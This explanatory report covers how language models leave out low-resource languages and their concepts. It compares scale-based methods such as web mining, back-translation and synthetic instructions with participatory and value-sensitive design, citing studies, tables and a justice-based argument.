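# Building Cultural and Conceptual Diversity into Language Models: Value-Sensitive and Participatory Methods

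## How language models are built and where speakers can take part

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text which pieces of text tend to follow others. Chatbots, translation tools and writing assistants run on such models. People speak roughly 7,000 languages, but the models work best in English and a small group of other widely written ones. Researchers call a language low-resource if it has little digital text, recorded speech or annotated data. The wider term non-dominant language covers any language, dialect or signed language that has little influence in technology, however many people use it.

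One broad remedy for languages that are poorly represented in models is to use larger models, more scraped text, machine translation and model-generated text. A competing remedy is to bring speakers of those languages into the work and give them some say over it. Comparing the two requires knowing at which stage of building a model a language is left out, and who decides what at that stage.

### The size of the imbalance

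In August 2026, 49.5% of websites with a known language were in English and 6.0% were in Spanish, the second most common language, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* counts pages instead of sites and puts English at about 20%, Chinese at 19% and Hindi at 3.8%. The position of small languages is less open to dispute than the share of English. *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) puts the share of languages with any significant presence online below 5%.

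The number of speakers explains surprisingly little of this. Bella and colleagues list speaker numbers alongside Wikipedia article counts from February 2023, and the table adds the counts for December 2026.

| Language | Speakers | Articles, February 2023 | Articles, December 2026 | Articles per 1,000 speakers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1 billion | 6,624,314 | 7,274,229 | at most 7 |
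| Bengali | 300 million | 134,966 | 193,830 | 0.6 |
| Swahili | 80 million | 76,417 | 140,354 | 1.8 |
| Hausa | 77 million | 21,190 | 122,404 | 1.6 |
| Pashto | 40 million | 17,202 | 77,285 | 1.9 |
| Breton | 200,000 | 78,361 | 92,133 | 461 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 50,000 | 15,859 | 15,957 | 319 |

In 2023, Wikipedia had slightly fewer articles in Swahili than in Breton, which has one four-hundredth as many speakers. Swahili has since overtaken Breton, but Breton still has some 260 times as many articles per speaker. Bella and colleagues point to the money and institutional support that minority languages in the Global North receive, even as their number of speakers falls.

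Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, looked for the same mismatch across all 7,613 documented languages. They scored each language on its strength offline (first-language speakers, and how securely it passes to children) and on its presence in web pages, Wikipedia, datasets, models and archives. About 2,000 languages, or 27%, scored above the median offline but below it online. Khanna and Li describe these as languages with millions of speakers, but that is an overstatement, because a language only has to score above the median offline to qualify, and a typical language has few speakers.

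### What a model can miss

Article counts measure coverage, meaning which languages, varieties, concepts and viewpoints a dataset or model can handle at all. They don't measure quality, or how correct, fluent and culturally fitting the text is by some stated test. Hausa Wikipedia grew almost sixfold in under four years, but the total doesn't show how much of that speakers wrote. In MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. No audit confirmed that figure, but *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) also cites earlier findings that some smaller editions contained text native speakers could not understand.

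Coverage also includes language, concepts and values, and a model can fail at each separately. A model covers a language if it can read and write it. Covering the language's concepts is harder. Swahili, for example, has no general word for rice, and *mchele* means uncooked rice. Bella and colleagues found that machine translation turned "This rice is tasty" into a grammatical Swahili sentence about tasty raw rice. A model that translates the sentence correctly might still fail to reflect its users' values, for example by advising a family on caring for an elderly parent according to another society's norms. Speakers of one language may disagree about those values, so more text in the language will not necessarily settle what the model should do.

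### Where languages drop out

Languages start to be left out before anyone builds a model. *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, a white paper from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that over 6,000 living languages lack support across mainstream devices, operating systems, browsers and applications. People who cannot easily type their language produce little text for a model to learn from.

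Developers then collect text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Most multilingual collections also include Wikipedia. Software guesses the language of each page, and a wrong guess can add the page to the wrong language's collection. Bella and colleagues describe models that learned from poor text, or from text in the wrong language, because no one on the team could read it. Common Crawl worked with language communities to build *CommonLID* (2026), a test of language-guessing software. It covers 109 languages, which is a real advance but still a small fraction of the world's 7,000.

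Filtering removes more, based on what developers consider good text. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that developers' own values shape the filters. Some teams strip out accents and "special characters", which does little harm in English but destroys differences of meaning in other languages. Collecting only English text also loses subject matter. Taylor (2026), in *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias*, examined more than 5.4 million research articles cited by Wikipedia editions and found 2.3 million that the English edition never mentions.

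At this stage speakers could decide whether their writing goes into the collection, which sites and varieties represent the language, and whether the labels are right, but usually nobody asks them. Since December 2024, Common Crawl has invited speakers of languages other than English to contribute through its Web Languages Project, though model developers who download the archive still choose how to filter it.

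Next comes tokenisation. A model processes text as tokens, short chunks from a fixed list. Developers commonly build the list with an algorithm that starts from single characters or bytes and keeps merging the most frequent neighbouring pair. Strings that are common in the collected text end up as one token, while words from a rare language shatter into fragments. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measures the effect on 997 sentences with translations in 200 languages:

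premium of language L = average of (tokens in the L sentence ÷ tokens in the matching English sentence)

The tokeniser of GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's models of 2019 and 2020, needed 19 times as many tokens for Shan, a language of Myanmar, as for English. Later tokenisers have narrowed the gap but not closed it. On technical teaching material, *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that GPT-4o, from 2024, needed 1.56 times as many tokens for Bengali as for English, and 2.37 times as many for Yoruba, though it treats the Yoruba figure as exploratory. Many developers charge by the token, so the same request costs more in these languages. The model can also work with less text at once, since a window of 128,000 tokens holds only as much Bengali as 82,000 tokens would hold of English.

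A low premium doesn't always mean that a tokeniser handles a language well. The tokeniser of T5, an older Google model, encodes Chinese in a fifth of the tokens that English needs. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* presumes that this is because its list of tokens includes many Chinese characters. But a tokeniser can also reach a low count by replacing whole stretches of unfamiliar script with a single "unknown" marker, which loses the text.

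The extra tokens may make answers less accurate. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, tested 11 models on exam questions in 16 African languages and, for ten of the models, compared accuracy with the average number of tokens per word. Accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 pairings of a model with an exam subject, though only 12 of these declines stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Languages whose words are split into more tokens also tend to have less training text, so tokenisation is probably only part of the cause. Speakers could choose which spelling system the token list should fit and check that it keeps meaningful word parts whole. They would have to do this early, since changing the list later means more training.

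In pretraining, the longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch of predictions. A language that makes up very little of the text therefore has very little influence on the model. Transfer helps offset this for many small languages, because patterns that the model learns from one language help it with another, particularly a related one. Transfer lets a model write passable text in a language that is rare in its training data, but it may also carry over the larger language's distinctions, so that the model's Swahili text uses English categories.

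The main choice at this stage is which languages share a model, and in what proportions. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) describes three arrangements. Large American firms mostly build models for more than 100 languages; universities, governments and nonprofits in the Global South build regional models for 10 to 20; and public and private groups train or adapt models for a single language. Speakers can influence the mixture if they help run a regional or single-language project, but seldom if their language is only a small part of a global model.

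A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow requests, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with a good answer. Translating English examples is a cheap way to get them in a low-resource language, but a model trained on those translations may learn to answer Americans' questions in good Yoruba. When speakers write the examples, they decide what people want help with and what a polite or useful reply sounds like.

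The next stage is training on preferences. Annotators compare several answers to the same request, and developers use their recorded choices, called preference data, to make the favoured kind of answer more likely. Speakers may be able to bring in their values as annotators, but Ziems and colleagues note that project managers and clients often decide which values the annotators' judgments should serve. Hiring Hausa speakers to rank answers under a rulebook from California changes who ranks the answers but not the rules they follow. Speakers would have a larger role if they wrote the rulebook or decided what happens when annotators disagree.

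Developers test the resulting model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring. If a language has no benchmark, the model's failures in that language go unmeasured. A benchmark can also mislead if it includes translated questions whose answers depend on American customs. Bella and colleagues point out that BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, does not measure similarity of meaning, and that METEOR, another score, accepts synonyms only in English. They use the term "language modelling bias" for uneven performance across languages under similar test conditions, which is found only by testing for it. Speakers of a language can help by deciding which questions to include and which answers are correct.

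Releasing a model requires decisions about its price, licence and permitted uses, and about who fixes mistakes. A community with authority over its data might refuse a release, or allow it for schools but forbid resale. Release also affects the first stage, data collection, because people post model output online and the next crawl collects it. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia's editors restricted paid translators after AI translations swapped sources and added unsupported sentences. Khanna and Li describe a second feedback loop, in which poor tools discourage people from writing their language online, leaving less text for the next model. This is plausible, but they have no data over time to test it.

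### Degrees of participation

Value-sensitive design is a method for identifying the people a technology affects, finding out what they value and using those values to guide technical choices. The people affected include those who never use the system, such as a patient whose doctor writes notes with a language model. Batya Friedman and colleagues developed the method in the United States in the 1990s. Participatory design gives the people affected a share in the decisions, rather than only asking them for data or opinions. It grew out of Scandinavian projects in the 1970s, in which trade unions and researchers worked together on the computer systems being introduced into workplaces.

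Either label can be applied to projects that give participants very little influence. The usual measure of influence is an eight-rung ladder that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969, in a study of citizens' part in public planning. The two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, aim to "educate" or "cure" participants, as *The Right to AI* (2025) explains, and give them no influence. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism. In language technology, these might be an announcement that a chatbot now works in Hausa, a survey of Hausa speakers, and a seat on an advisory board that the company may ignore. Speakers begin to gain power at partnership, where they and the developers decide jointly. They gain more with delegated power, which gives them the final word on part of the project, such as the tests. At the top rung, citizen control, a community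 body would own the data and direct the project.

*The urban right to AI* (2026) says the point of the ladder is that participation is "a distribution of power, not a count of attendees". Most work ranks low by that measure. *COACT* (Petti, Claus and colleagues), a guide to building language technology with communities, cites a finding that most participatory AI projects inform or consult people but do not share control. One reason it gives is that meaningful participation can be slow and costly.

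Arnstein's ladder has no obvious place for supplying data, the most common role in language technology. A speaker may be well paid to record a hundred hours of speech but make no decisions about the project. Scales made for language work deal with this role more directly. *Co-creation for Sign Language Processing and Machine Translation* (2025) grades projects from −1 to 4. Signers have no part in producing data at level 1 or below, and at levels 3 and 4 they can produce data and take other roles.

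*Vavanagi* (2026), which describes a community-run platform for the Hula language of Papua New Guinea, sorts projects into five levels according to who started the project, who shapes its goals and methods, who leads the daily work, and who owns and controls the data. At the lowest level, outsiders consult the community, perhaps only once before launch. At level 3, the community runs operations that outsiders designed, and at the top level it holds all four powers. These powers tend to go together, since outsiders who start a project usually design it too. Asking who holds each power is more useful for judging a real project than calling it "participatory", because the answers can be checked.

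Such scales rank how much power participants have, and whether more power leads to better data or models is a separate empirical question. They also treat the community as a single party. Petti and colleagues warn that most groups have conflicting concerns and power structures of their own, and that projects trying to reach marginalised people often end up dealing with intermediaries instead. A project can therefore give a language board or a council of elders substantial power while leaving the language's other speakers with very little.

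## The case for reaching more languages through scale, translation and synthetic text

Supporters of large-scale engineering argue that participatory projects are too slow to reach thousands of languages. A project that gives speakers real control has to find money, recruit people and settle disagreements, and this work has to start over for each new language. A single multilingual model can be trained on hundreds of languages at once.

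Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, describe how Meta built automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns speech into text, for more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no such system had covered before. They make a moral argument for this work: "Not building ASR for long-tail languages is itself a decision". (Long-tail languages are the many with little data.) Researchers who hold back for fear of exploiting a community also leave it without dictation, subtitles or searchable recordings of its own stories, and younger speakers may then drift to a language that has them. Keren and colleagues still want speakers to be involved and paid, but they don't think everything else should wait until each community has its own project.

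They also have evidence that broad multilingual training narrows the gaps between languages. On eight high-resource languages, OpenAI's Whisper made 2.0 errors per 100 characters and Meta's largest model made 2.4. On a test of 81 languages, Whisper averaged 22.6 and Meta's model 5.6. Meta had trained partly on recordings from the same collections as the tests, which probably helped. Size doesn't seem to be the main reason, since a Meta model about as large as Whisper averaged 7.8. Similarly, in Meta's companion translation project, *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) found that specialised models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) translated at least as well as a general model with 70 billion. The case for adding languages and data is therefore stronger than the case for making models larger.

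### Mining the web and borrowing from related languages

In 2022 Google Translate supported Corsican and Frisian, which each have under a million native speakers, but not Bhojpuri, which has about 51 million. Bapna, Caswell and colleagues (2022) set out to fix this in *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages*. They had no useful translated examples for most languages, so they did without them and looked for any text they could find.

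First they trained language-guessing software on text samples in 1,629 languages, including some samples that native speakers had written for the purpose. A fast version labelled every sentence on the crawled pages. The team then threw out any sentence whose label differed from the most common label on its page, since a lone "Oromo" sentence on an Italian page is probably a mistake. For this step they grouped languages that the software often confused, so that they would not discard good text mislabelled as a closely related language. Word lists and a slower, more accurate model then removed more errors. In an audit of 72 of the resulting collections, between 70% and 100% of the text was in the right language, with a median of 80%.

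The translation model learned how to translate by training on sentence pairs in about 100 well-resourced languages, and it learned the patterns of over 1,000 others from plain text. Because Bhojpuri resembles Hindi, a model can learn to translate Bhojpuri without training on any Bhojpuri translations. Translation improved for most of the small languages as the model trained on more text in similar ones.

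Back-translation then makes further use of the plain text. The model translates real Bhojpuri sentences into English, and developers train on the resulting pairs in the other direction, from English to Bhojpuri. The model therefore learns to write Bhojpuri from genuine examples, even though the English may be clumsy.

With this method, Google's models confused words that appear in similar contexts, so "tiger" could be translated as "miniature crocodile". Anyone who cannot read the language may miss such an error. Native speakers guided the work and evaluated the output, and some contributed technically. Bapna and colleagues say that researchers unfamiliar with a language and its community could not have filled this role. Mining had reached over a thousand languages, but checking a language properly and consulting its speakers took so much effort that Google attempted it for only 30, of which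 24 were good enough to launch.

Meta's No Language Left Behind, also from 2022, aimed to translate 200 languages well with a single model. Translation quality tends to fall as more languages share a model, but Alastruey and colleagues credit the project with showing that careful data collection and design could largely avoid this. The project also commissioned professional translations of about 6,000 Wikipedia sentences into 44 languages.

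### What speakers did in the newest projects

*Omnilingual MT* raises the number of languages to 1,600, but the system does not handle all of them well. The team reports that the number of languages models can interpret sufficiently well has doubled, from about 200 to over 400. Translating into a language is harder than translating out of it, and the system does so with better than trivial results for about 1,200 languages. The broadest test uses only the Bible, because few other texts exist in so many languages. The team trained the system on other books of the Bible and tested it on the Gospel of John, so a good score is weak evidence that it can translate everyday writing such as text messages.

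Back-translation also helped here, raising a score for translation from English into the languages with the least data from 20.0 to 24.3 out of 100. The score is based on matching strings of characters. Synthetic text could supplement real text but not replace it. In a separate test of proportions, results for the languages with the least data were best when synthetic text made up 10% to 20% of the training mix. Larger shares did not help them further, though better-resourced languages kept improving.

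Speakers of low-resource languages took part in *Omnilingual MT* mainly as translators. Meta commissioned translations of roughly 2,200 sentences into 109 of these languages and let translators work from any of eight widely used languages, including Swahili and Spanish. This was sensible, because the most fluent speakers of a small language often know the national language better than English. But the original paragraphs were written in English, Mandarin, Spanish, Russian and German, so speakers of the 109 languages were still translating text about subjects other people had chosen. Partner organisations supplied another 1.4 million sentence pairs.

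The speech project gave speakers more freedom. Meta planned to record ten native speakers per language, for an hour each, in 350 to 400 languages. Local organisations recruited and paid the speakers, who chose from more than 1,500 questions and could stray from the topic. One began by imagining life as a bird and ended by describing the nesting habits of local species. Speakers also checked the language labels on samples from 206 languages, and 20 of the labels were wrong.

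Even so, the planned recordings came to at most 4,000 hours, while the model first learned from 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech. Meta also wrote the questions and designed the system, so speakers mostly supplied and checked data. They may gain more influence after release, because Meta published the models and a way to add languages without retraining. Keren and colleagues tested this method on 32 languages withheld from training. Given ten transcribed examples, the model made 14.4 errors per 100 characters, compared with 26.3 for the best model without examples. Even the lower error rate is too high for reliable subtitles, but it could make an archive roughly searchable.

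Languages covered in research do not automatically reach products. *Meta Latest Lab With Real-Time Multilingual Transcription* (Stasimioti, 2026) reports that Meta trained Muse Voice Transcribe, a newer model for live transcription and captions, on just over 70 languages. Google's ambitions remain broad. *AI for everyone in every language* (Manyika, 2026) describes a move beyond text translation to models that understand languages "exactly as they are expressed".

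### UPDESH: making instructions for 13 Indian languages

The request-and-answer examples used in fine-tuning are scarcer than ordinary text. Engineers can make more by machine-translating a good English collection, or by giving a model a text in the local language and having it write questions and answers about that text. Some also machine-translate pretraining text, in one case producing a trillion tokens.

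Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *UPDESH*, did both. They reasoned that mathematics and logic vary little between cultures, so translation is safe for those, while creative writing and cultural knowledge need local sources. The pipeline had five steps:

1. Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, translated mathematics problems, puzzles and other reasoning exercises from English. With the English originals, this part has 7.3 million examples.
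2. The team gathered Wikipedia pages in each language. To cover culture, they also followed Wikipedia's categories on the culture of India and its states two or three levels down, and sampled 26,800 items on subjects such as festivals, food and religious practice.
3. Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote questions from these texts and then answered them. This part has 2.15 million examples, including stories, dialogues, summaries and translations.
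4. Software removed text that was too repetitive or seemed to be in the wrong language. Most categories lost under 2%, but translations from English lost 17%. Assamese lost the most, because the model often wrote Bengali instead.
5. The team translated samples of the first part back into English to compare them with the originals. For the second part, native speakers rated 2,000 examples in five of the languages.

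The speakers saw about one in a thousand of the generated examples and gave about 10,000 ratings on a scale from 0 to 2. Only 27 were zeros, so little of that text was unusable, but this doesn't show that most of it was good. Ratings of the same items by OpenAI's GPT-4o matched theirs 96% to 98% of the time on toxicity but only 45% to 60% of the time on matters such as fluency, so an automatic judge is least able to replace speakers on those matters.

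Chitale and colleagues then trained two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4, on each part separately and on both together. Higher scores are better.

| Training data | Llama, understanding | Llama, generation | Phi-4, understanding | Phi-4, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 28.6 | 12.7 | 56.2 | 28.6 |
| Translated part only | 41.5 | 8.2 | 56.8 | 1.8 |
| Part written from local text only | 48.5 | 19.7 | 59.2 | 32.0 |
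| Both | 44.0 | 32.3 | 59.2 | 32.7 |

They conclude that generating from local text beats plain translation, but the comparison is not entirely clean. The generation tests covered translation and summarisation, and only the training data generated from local text includes those tasks. A model trained only on puzzles and mathematics might do badly at them however its training data was produced.

Models trained on the full dataset beat those trained on three earlier collections in most of the standard tests. The results on everyday, India-centred questions were closer. When GPT-4o chose the better of two answers, a version of UPDESH trained on shorter passages came first, with a rating of 1,696. IndicAlign, an earlier mix of translated, generated and crowdsourced examples, came second with 1,659, ahead of standard UPDESH with 1,607. The translated part alone got a higher rating than the part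 written from local text, though it won a smaller share of its comparisons. These results only weakly support the idea that local sources made the answers more fitting, particularly because GPT-4o's judgements of fluency had matched speakers' judgements poorly.

Relying on Wikipedia also limits what the method can find. Chitale and colleagues warn that this may favour well-documented urban customs over rural and minority ones. The problem would be worse for a language whose Wikipedia is small or full of uncorrected machine translation.

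### Rewriting the questions and choosing the teacher

Another way to improve translated data is to change the prompts before a model answers them. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) translated 10,000 real English prompts into each of 12 languages and had Google's Gemma 3 27B rewrite them. One rewrite made the wording more natural. For example, a German prompt about Thanksgiving dinner used *Erntedankfest*, the German harvest festival. A second adapted the prompt to local culture, replacing Thanksgiving with Christmas. A third made the task harder. Gemma then answered each version, and the team trained a smaller model on the results.

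Making translated prompts sound more natural barely changed most test scores on its own. Cultural rewriting raised accuracy on a general knowledge test from 52.5% to 57.9%. Scores rose about 7 points on culturally sensitive questions and 2 on the rest. This suggests the content of translated prompts is a bigger problem than their awkward phrasing. But cultural rewriting also raised mathematics scores by almost 10 points, so some of the benefit presumably has little to do with culture.

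All 12 languages are European, and human evaluators compared outputs in only two of them, both high-resource. Welsh and Basque were among the weakest, and rewriting for naturalness slightly lowered mathematics scores in both. Mora and colleagues say the method will not work for a language that existing models cannot already handle, which excludes many of the languages the engineering case is supposed to help.

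The choice of teacher, the model that writes the synthetic data, also matters. In *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) had ten teachers write examples in six languages and trained 240 smaller "student" models on them. They scored each teacher on the variety and quality of its examples and on how much its students improved. Gemma 3 27B came first, and Llama 3.1 70B, which is over twice as large, came ninth. Across the nine teachers of known size, size did not significantly predict the score, although nine models are too few to rule out a modest effect. Scores were higher in languages that make up more of Common Crawl. This suggests that synthetic data is best in languages that already have the most text and so need it least, but with only six languages the finding is tentative.

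Miranda and colleagues then tested their advice on Tagalog, which was not included in the scoring. A small model trained on 10,000 examples from Gemma scored 49.5 on a Filipino benchmark, against 47.7 with examples from GPT-4o mini and 47.2 with public Tagalog data, some of it probably also synthetic. One author, a native speaker, rated 50 examples from each of three teachers on a scale of 1 to 5 without knowing which teacher had produced them.

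| Teacher | Average score over the six languages | Tagalog fluency | Tagalog cultural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.46 | 2.80 | 2.74 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.71 | 2.48 | 3.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.73 | 4.10 | 4.22 |

On this scale, 3 meant understandable but noticeably awkward, and two of the three teacher models scored below it on fluency. Aya wrote less fluently than GPT-4o mini but was more culturally accurate, so fluency is not a reliable guide to cultural accuracy. The evidence is limited because there was only one rater, and newer models may well write better Tagalog. Still, Gemma's ratings show that a well-chosen model can produce mostly natural text in a language with moderate resources. For languages with very little data, Miranda and colleagues recommend collecting new material as well.

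### The assumption behind the case

The engineering case depends on the assumption that these languages mainly need more text or speech of the kind English already has. Some evidence supports this. In Meta's speech system, 95% of languages with at least 10 hours of transcribed training speech had fewer than 10 errors per 100 characters, compared with 36% of those with less.

But Alastruey and colleagues, who have gathered more of this material than almost anyone, say that larger datasets do not reliably bring broader or fairer coverage. Existing collections lean towards formal and religious writing and contain little dialect or everyday speech. Back-translation and mining multiply what people have already put online, and translation from English adds what English speakers chose to write about. These methods cannot capture a concept or custom that nobody has written down unless someone asks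 the language's speakers about it.

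## The case for value-sensitive design

Asking a language's speakers helps only if developers know whom to ask, what to ask, and how to use the answers in designing software. Value-sensitive design is probably the most developed method for doing this. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". This definition can include morning tea, but they concentrate on values with moral weight, such as privacy and fairness. They hold that a design makes some values easier to support and others harder, but does not determine how people will use it. For example, an office calendar that shows everyone's appointments makes it easier to hold staff accountable but harder for them to keep their appointments private.

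### From a value to a design requirement

The method has three kinds of investigation, and designers move back and forth between them. In the conceptual investigation, they work out who is affected and what is at stake. Direct stakeholders use the system or its output, and indirect stakeholders are affected by other people's use of it. One person can be both, like a city planner who uses planning software and lives in the city. Since almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder, Friedman and colleagues advise giving priority to people who are strongly affected and to large groups that are somewhat affected. Designers list the benefits and harms for each group, match them to values, and define those values precisely enough to check a design against them.

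In the empirical investigation, designers study the people involved through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. The results can correct the designers' first guesses. One team tested a live video view of a plaza as a substitute for an office window, and realised that passers-by were indirect stakeholders. The team surveyed 750 passers-by and found that more women than men worried about privacy. In the technical investigation, designers examine how existing features help or hinder a value, then build features that support it.

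Research on browser cookies, the small files that websites store on visitors' computers, shows how designers can turn a value into requirements. Friedman and a team of researchers started with informed consent, an idea from research ethics, and broke it into five criteria. A site should disclose the likely benefits and harms, and the user should understand them, be competent to decide, act freely, and have a clear chance to accept or decline. The team checked two browsers against these criteria and found that both still accepted every cookie by default in 1999, as they had in 1995. They then altered the Mozilla browser to show each new cookie in a sidebar, where users could click it to open its controls. Trials during development led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to their definition of informed consent, because people who face constant requests for consent may start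 to answer without thinking.

A translation tool can illustrate the same steps. Pratham Books, a nonprofit, publishes children's books in 280 languages with the help of community translators. Santy and colleagues gave the translators a tool that offered a rough version of each sentence and a drop-down list of two-word suggestions. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (Mukhija, Choudhury and Bali, 2021) used the project as a case study. Santy and colleagues' findings fit value-sensitive design well, although the team was not following it.

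In a conceptual investigation, designers would count the translators as direct stakeholders, along with the children who read the results. Speakers of the language's other dialects would be indirect stakeholders, because the tool's preferred wording might become the norm in print. One value at stake is the translators' autonomy, their ability to decide and act in ways they think will achieve their goals. The empirical investigation would bring in what the translators told Santy and colleagues, and the technical investigation would turn it into features:

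| What autonomy might mean for a translator | What translators reported | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a sentence before seeing the machine's version | Constant suggestions disrupted their thinking | Show suggestions only on request |
| Shaping the story as a whole | They wanted to translate within paragraphs, not sentence by sentence | Display and edit text by paragraph |
| Choosing how to work | Their preference for mouse or keyboard depended on their device | Support both |

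Showing suggestions only on request could slow translators down, and the tool was meant to save time. A designer might compromise by letting translators call up a suggestion with one keystroke, then go back to them to see whether that works. Santy and colleagues learned about these preferences after building the tool. Mukhija and colleagues point out that designing it with the translators could have avoided repeated work.

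### Finding out which tools speakers want

A developer who can afford to build only one tool also has to find out which one speakers want most. Mukhija and colleagues borrow methods for this from economics and psychology. In contingent valuation, an interviewer asks people for the highest price they would pay for a feature, such as voice input in a search app. Most people struggle to price something they have never bought, and some answer without considering what they can afford. A yes-or-no question about a set price is easier to answer, but it tends to inflate the results because people like to agree.

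Other methods present whole products. A respondent might rate a $100 spell-checker in their own language and a $30 voice search in English, each from 0 to 10. But one person's 7 may be another's 5, which makes the ratings hard to combine. In a choice experiment, people pick one option from several, as they would in a shop. Analysts assume that an option's value to a person is the sum of what its features are worth, plus a random part for everything they cannot observe:

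value of an option = (weight₁ × feature₁) + (weight₂ × feature₂) + … + (price weight × price) + random part

If V is this value without the random part, a common version called the multinomial logit model gives the chance that someone picks option j:

probability of choosing j = exp(V of j) ÷ sum of exp(V) over all the options

Analysts find the weights that best fit people's choices, then divide a feature's weight by the price weight and reverse the sign to get the feature's value in money. If support for the respondent's own language had a weight of 0.6 and each dollar of price a weight of −0.02, that support would be worth $30. The model is known to handle similar options poorly. If researchers add a second, nearly identical English voice search, the model predicts that it will draw users from all the other options in proportion to their popularity, when most would probably come from the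 first English voice search.

This works only if the options include features that matter to people. Interviewers can find these features through laddering, which means asking repeatedly why something is important. A speaker might want voice messages because they help them stay in touch, and want to stay in touch because it makes them feel safe.

Mukhija and colleagues proposed these methods but did not test them with a speaker community. Willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay, so a developer who added up the amounts would favour richer communities. For choosing between multilingual models, Mukhija and colleagues suggest a principle from the philosopher John Rawls that gives priority to the worst-off languages. They also warn against assuming that people want tools in their own language, since some speakers of minority languages would rather have tools in a majority language that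 offers better economic opportunities.

### Documenting data and sorting risks

Value-sensitive design has also produced a way of documenting data. In 2018 the linguist Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, structured descriptions from which users can learn whose language a dataset contains. *Societal Impacts of Language Technology* (Bender, 2024) lists the sections of the third version, which include the creators' reasons for choosing the material, its language varieties, the people who produced and annotated the language, the quality of the recordings, and known limitations.

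Data statements are meant to expose mismatches between the people in the data and the people who will use the system. A clinic could learn from one that a speech recogniser's Hausa recordings all came from young men in one city, and expect trouble with older rural patients. A statement about a Hausa text collection could reveal how much of it was uncorrected machine translation. But a data statement does not change the data, and it only helps if someone reads and acts on it. It is also much easier to write for a commissioned dataset than for a web crawl whose authors are mostly unknown. Bender calls data statements "not a panacea" and says they probably won't help with some problems, such as the privacy risks of software that guesses people's identity from their language.

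Bender and the linguist Alexandra D'Arcy also used the distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders to sort the risks of language technology:

| Stakeholder | Situation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Uses the technology by choice | Dictation software does not work for the speaker's dialect, which suggests that the dialect is inadequate |
| Direct | Has to use it | An automated agent screens emergency calls and cannot understand the caller |
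| Direct | Helps to develop it | An annotator does distressing work for low pay, without psychological support |
| Indirect | Suffers harm as an individual | Police arrest someone because of a faulty machine translation |
| Indirect | Suffers harm as part of a community | A disease-warning system that relies on social media fails in a community whose dialect the software does not recognise |
| Indirect | Contributes data unknowingly | A developer trains a model on someone's posts without asking |

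Developers can easily miss the indirect cases, because people who never open the software leave no complaints or usage records.

### The argument from injustice

Methods for choosing and documenting tools do not explain what is wrong with leaving out a language's concepts. Paula Helm, Gábor Bella, Gertraud Koch and Fausto Giunchiglia, who work across media studies, computer science and anthropology, argue that it is an injustice. Their argument has four steps:

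1. Some communities have concepts that dominant languages do not name, and these concepts matter in daily life. A speaker in South India may have to choose among 16 words for a cousin, and choosing correctly is basic politeness.
2. Technology designed around dominant languages cannot properly express all of these concepts, so people who use it must simplify what they say.
3. Being unable to make one's experience understood for lack of shared concepts is a hermeneutical injustice.
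4. Adding languages without changing the design spreads this injustice to more people.

A system's design can cause errors that more text would not fix. French and Italian both have plenty of text, and both distinguish male from female cousins. But a system that translates from French to Italian through English can still turn a female cousin into a male one, because the English word "cousin" has no gender.

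The claim is less clearly true of current language models. They have no built-in list of English concepts, and they may learn a distinction from text in which speakers make it. In 2021 White and Cotterell used artificial languages to test the transformer, the basic design of these models. They found that it handled verb-first sentences better than the subject–verb–object order of English, so its word-order bias does not favour English. Many other languages need more tokens than English does, which is better evidence for the argument.

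The philosopher Miranda Fricker distinguishes hermeneutical injustice from testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads listeners to give a speaker too little credit. Her best-known example of hermeneutical injustice is a woman harassed at work before the term "sexual harassment" existed, who had no accepted way to explain what was happening to her. Speakers in South India, by contrast, already have their words for cousins and understand one another, but they can't get the meaning through a tool that other people designed. The charge of injustice is therefore more convincing when people depend on such a tool than when they can easily do without it. An asylum seeker, for example, depends on machine translation if officials use it to read the claim.

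The four researchers use a contrast from the anthropologist Anna Tsing to explain why adding languages is not enough. Scalable diversity includes only what fits an existing system without altering it, while meaningful diversity changes the system. If a developer adds Swahili to a database that has a single entry for "rice", the database covers one more language, but the Swahili words for uncooked and cooked rice share an entry. Giving each word its own entry requires changing the database's structure with help from someone who knows Swahili. The four researchers have helped build a lexical database on this principle.

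By this standard, the number of languages a system supports is a poor measure of whether it serves their speakers. Scalable methods can still preserve meaningful differences. Meta's speakers recorded answers in their own words, and a model trained on such material might learn distinctions that no engineer planned for.

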